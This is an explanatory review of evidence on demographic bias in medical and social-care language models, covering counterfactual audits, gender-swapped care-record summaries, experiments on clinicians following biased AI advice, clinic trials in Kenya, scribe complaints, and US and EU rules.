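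Even a reliable contradiction would not show that the model created the association. ClinicalBERT started from a model already trained on general text, so it could have learned the association there. The audit is better evidence that some bias comes from outside the clinical notes than that it comes from outside the training data altogether.

More data could also fail to help because much of the text about transgender patients concerns mental health or gender care, and little concerns back pain. Adding text with the same emphasis could strengthen a model's association between the label "transgender" and mental health assessments. Adding cases in which a patient's identity is stated but makes no difference might weaken that association, although none of these studies tested this.

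Training on the task itself has shown some benefit. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real emergency visits by children. Each model rated a child's urgency from 1 to 5, then rated it again after the team added one detail, such as a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance. Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16.02% of comparisons. After training on about 117,000 triage cases that nurses had rated, it changed its rating in 5.27%. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

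The models always gave their most likely answer, so random variation is unlikely to explain the improvement. But some of the added details, such as arrival by ambulance, could reasonably affect a rating.

### Telling a model to ignore identity

The prompt in that test instructed the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and many other details, but their ratings changed anyway. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, nevertheless describes prompts as a promising way to reduce bias.

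Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested a fairness prompt on two epilepsy cases. In the first, a 32-year-old with normal brain tests has had three episodes of falling, shaking and losing consciousness. The patient is a male banker from Texas in one version, and an undocumented woman from Mexico who "smells terrible" and wears dirty clothes in the other. The correct answer in both is epilepsy.

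The fairness prompt asked the model to consider what the diagnosis would be without the irrelevant facts. Six models answered each version ten times with and without it. These are the percentages of correct diagnoses:

| Model | Banker, no prompt | Woman, no prompt | Banker, with prompt | Woman, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
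| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All six | 58 | 13 | 68 | 42 |

The average gap fell from 45 points to 27, but the models responded very differently. The prompt eliminated the gap for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped diagnosing the woman correctly at all. Grok's gap shrank mainly because Grok became much worse at diagnosing the banker. Without the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap because it never diagnosed either patient correctly.

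In the second case, the question was whether to change a patient's medication after another seizure. The prompt reduced the average gap from 25 points to 8. Claude Opus 4.5 answered this question correctly every time, with or without the prompt, so its performance on one epilepsy question did not predict its performance on the other.

The paired patients differ in sex, origin, work and cleanliness, so the study cannot show which detail caused the gaps. Sex alone could justify some difference in the first case, because seizure-like attacks with a psychological cause are more common in women and normal brain tests do not rule them out. Bhansali and colleagues also used only two cases, and running them ten times does not show how the prompt would work on other cases.

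The prompt may have helped partly by making the models recheck their answers, since accuracy also rose for the banker. Comparing it with a prompt that only told the models to recheck carefully would check this. A hospital would also need to test any fairness prompt on its own model and cases.

A hospital could instead run each case twice, with and without the patient's identity, and show a clinician both answers when they differ. The clinician could then accept a longer stay for an unhoused patient with pneumonia and reject a mental health assessment for someone who had hurt their back lifting a box.

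## From a model's error to harm in care

A performance gap injures a patient only if several things happen in turn. A clinic or council has to use the software, and the software has to make more errors for that patient's group. Someone then has to act on an error, and the resulting change in care has to damage the patient's health. For a group of $N$ patients, the number of extra injuries is roughly

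$$N \times (e_1 - e_2) \times a \times h$$

where $e_1$ is the error rate for the group, $e_2$ is the rate for other patients, $a$ is the share of errors that someone acts on and $h$ is the share of those that cause an injury. With 100,000 patients, a five-point gap, half of the errors acted on and one injury per 100 of those, there would be 25 extra injuries.

Many studies have measured gaps in error rates. Fewer have measured how often people act on the errors, and hardly any have measured injuries.

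### Software already in use

Adoption is the best documented step. *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Australian doctors now use AI scribes. The British charity CARE (2026) reports that in the UK, 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and 98% of general practitioners have access to it.

Over half of England's councils use LLMs to support social workers, according to the London School of Economics news release *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). It is unclear which models the councils use, which matters because two models of the same generation can treat the same person's record very differently.

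### Summaries of social care records

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) ran an identity-swap test on real records. Social workers at a London council had written descriptions of older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected 617 of these descriptions, each 200 to 500 words long, and used Llama 3 to create a gender-swapped version of each. The selection excluded records that would not be comparable after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

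Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced $617 \times 2 \times 4 \times 6 = 29{,}616$ summaries. (The news release calls these pairs, but there were half as many pairs.) Two of the models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019. The other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came out in 2024. Rickman counted words on four themes in the summaries:

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
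|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any theme or for any single word. Because Llama 3's counts were nearly equal, the swapping process is unlikely to have caused Gemma's gap.

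The use of some words differed much more. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often to say that a woman was coping despite her impairments. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, it described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and the woman as independent and able to look after herself.

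Gemma mostly left out facts about women instead of inventing facts about men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was not in the record.

The theme totals are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the test treated every word as independent even though Gemma produced 12 summaries from each record. The results for single words are more reliable, since Rickman also compared the two versions of each record. Part of the gap may come from Gemma's phrasing. It often began women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes", and it used "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men. Under a length limit, those words leave less room for illnesses.

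The wording could affect care because English councils allocate care by need, and care managers use the records to judge how much help someone needs and how soon. A manager who read only the summaries of the patient with poor mobility would probably give the man priority. Rickman expects an in-person visit to correct some, but not all, of these impressions.

However, no social worker used the summaries and Rickman observed no decisions about care, so the study does not show whether the unequal summaries would lead to unequal care. Researchers could test this by giving social workers one version of each summary at random and asking how many hours of care they would approve. The summaries would need to come from current models, because the Gemma model in the study was a small one from 2024.

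Much of the other evidence on gender is even less directly related to care decisions. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias, but one of these looked at recommendation letters.

### Whether people act on the error

People can pass on a model's bias even when their own decisions show none. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned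 that he was Muslim.

Some participants received no advice. Others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model, either in a fair version or in one the team had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table shows the odds of calling the police for Black men compared with White men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned. A value of 1 means no difference.

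| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Others, Black men | Others, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men. Medical training did not protect against the effect.

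Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep to their own unbiased judgement. Strong evidence shows that clinicians followed flags less closely than recommendations. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.8, while a biased flag had no significant effect. The evidence that flags shrank the racial gap is weaker, because the confidence interval for the gap among clinicians who saw flags (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. Flags also weakened the effect of good advice, since the fair model's recommendations multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7 and its flags by 1.6.

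A neutral tone would not solve the problem in the social care summaries. Participants in the experiment could compare the flag with a description of the call, but a social worker who reads only the summary cannot take into account a chest infection that it leaves out.

A newer trial found that physicians accepted good advice equally for a White male patient and a Black female patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. The script was the same, but half the physicians saw a White man and half saw a Black woman. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman.

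The advice on the first two of the four questions was identical for both patients, so the trial did not test whether physicians would notice advice that was worse for one of them. It also used a single case, with only 25 physicians per patient.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines real visits at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for feedback on their notes. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those. In 118 visits, the advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original plan. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the potentially harmful advice.

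Harmful advice was about equally common for children and for adults under 60. Clinicians adopted 13 of 15 harmful recommendations for patients aged 40 to 59, but 25 of 56 for those aged 18 to 39. This difference could be due to chance, since the numbers are small and there are several age groups to compare. If it is real, $a$ in the formula differs between groups, and equal error rates could still lead to unequal harm.

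Human review does not reliably remove errors. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that documentation improved when clinicians worked with LLMs, but that factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Doctors in the RaDaR trial also became more confident in their wrong diagnoses.

### Complaints and documented errors

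Reports of what happens to patients come mainly from complaints. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary. Staff eventually corrected it, but the patient described the experience as traumatising. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient who was wrongly told they had demyelination, which is damage to the insulation around nerves, after a scribe dropped the word "null". The two accounts may concern the same person.

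Another patient, who has a communication disability, said the AI notes did not match what they meant. This complaint comes closest to linking an error to a patient's group. But the patient also said GPs had disregarded two letters from a speech therapist about their needs, so a doctor writing the notes by hand might have misunderstood them too.

Simulated consultations suggest that such patients face a higher risk, depending on the type of impairment. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* reports nearly perfect recognition of speech affected by a cleft palate but much lower accuracy for phonological impairment, in which a person mixes up or leaves out speech sounds. Accent did not significantly affect the total number of errors in the summaries.

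Other complaints concern missing or false information. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient says that details entered online repeatedly failed to reach the GP, that things were missed as a result, and that AI summaries made the system dangerous. CARE reports that research by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that AI transcription tools used in social work had put false warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. Such a warning could lead to an unnecessary intervention or stay in a person's file for years.

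Lawyers and researchers also warn of harm that has yet to be documented. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) reports concerns that hard-to-spot mistakes in notes could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) argues that transcription tools could give social workers much more time with people but could have serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

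None of these accounts documents a physical injury caused by software working worse for one group. They also don't show that scribes make care less safe overall. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

Complaints probably miss many cases, because patients have to read their records and recognise a mistake. A family that receives mistranslated discharge instructions may never find out. Studies of live care were also rare until recently. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) found only four published by April 2025, and they note that such studies seldom measure effects on patients' health.

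A scribe could also harm care without making an error, if patients say less because it is recording them. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were comfortable with one when discussing domestic abuse. Disabled people were more likely than others to be uncomfortable. The poll did not measure whether anyone had withheld information.

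### Benefits where doctors are scarce

The same software may help patients who have little access to doctors. Most patients at Penda's clinics see clinical officers, who train for three or four years and treat almost every kind of illness. A newer version of the clinics' GPT-4o tool checks each record in the background and interrupts only when it detects a serious problem.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. When staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.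 Penda and OpenAI ran the study together.

A randomised trial in the same network then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

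Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result probably reversed because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. With or without adjustment, the trial did not show a clear benefit to health.

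The tool did improve the notes, with 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and it cost about four US cents per patient. Its effect on treatment failure did not appear to vary by age or sex, but only 136 patients were over 55. At a 2% failure rate, that group would have had about three failures, far too few to reveal a difference.

The trial also shows why injuries from unequal performance would be hard to detect, which makes the lack of documented injuries weak evidence that none occur. Most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so a tool can change many decisions without a measurable effect on health. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. To include that many people from a group that makes up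 5% of patients, researchers would have to enrol two million.

A model can perform worse for one group and still be better than the care that group would otherwise get. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when the cases were in Kinyarwanda, the country's most widely spoken language, but still outscored the clinicians. Withdrawing the models because of this gap could leave Kinyarwanda speakers worse off, if the models' advantage on written cases carries over to real patients. The Kenyan trial gives some reason to doubt that it does.

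### Who has to check

In the United States, the main duty comes from a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule applies to tools that support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*). The rule does not explicitly require anyone to measure error rates by group.

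This duty is still in force. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the US health department (HHS, 2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain. Enforcement is less certain. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology noted that the department had reorganised and removed several online resources for helping organisations comply.

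The department has since issued a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin, as described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more, even if nobody intended it, and performance gaps usually arise this way. It is unclear how far the change will weaken the separate duty under Section 1557.

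The EU's AI Act places more of the burden on developers. For high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how well the system performs for specific groups. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028.

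Software that does not count as a medical device can fall outside such rules. Stanciuc reports that 27 AI scribes are in use in England and that none is regulated as a medical device. That could change, because a national commission was due to advise the UK's medicines and devices regulator on AI in 2026.
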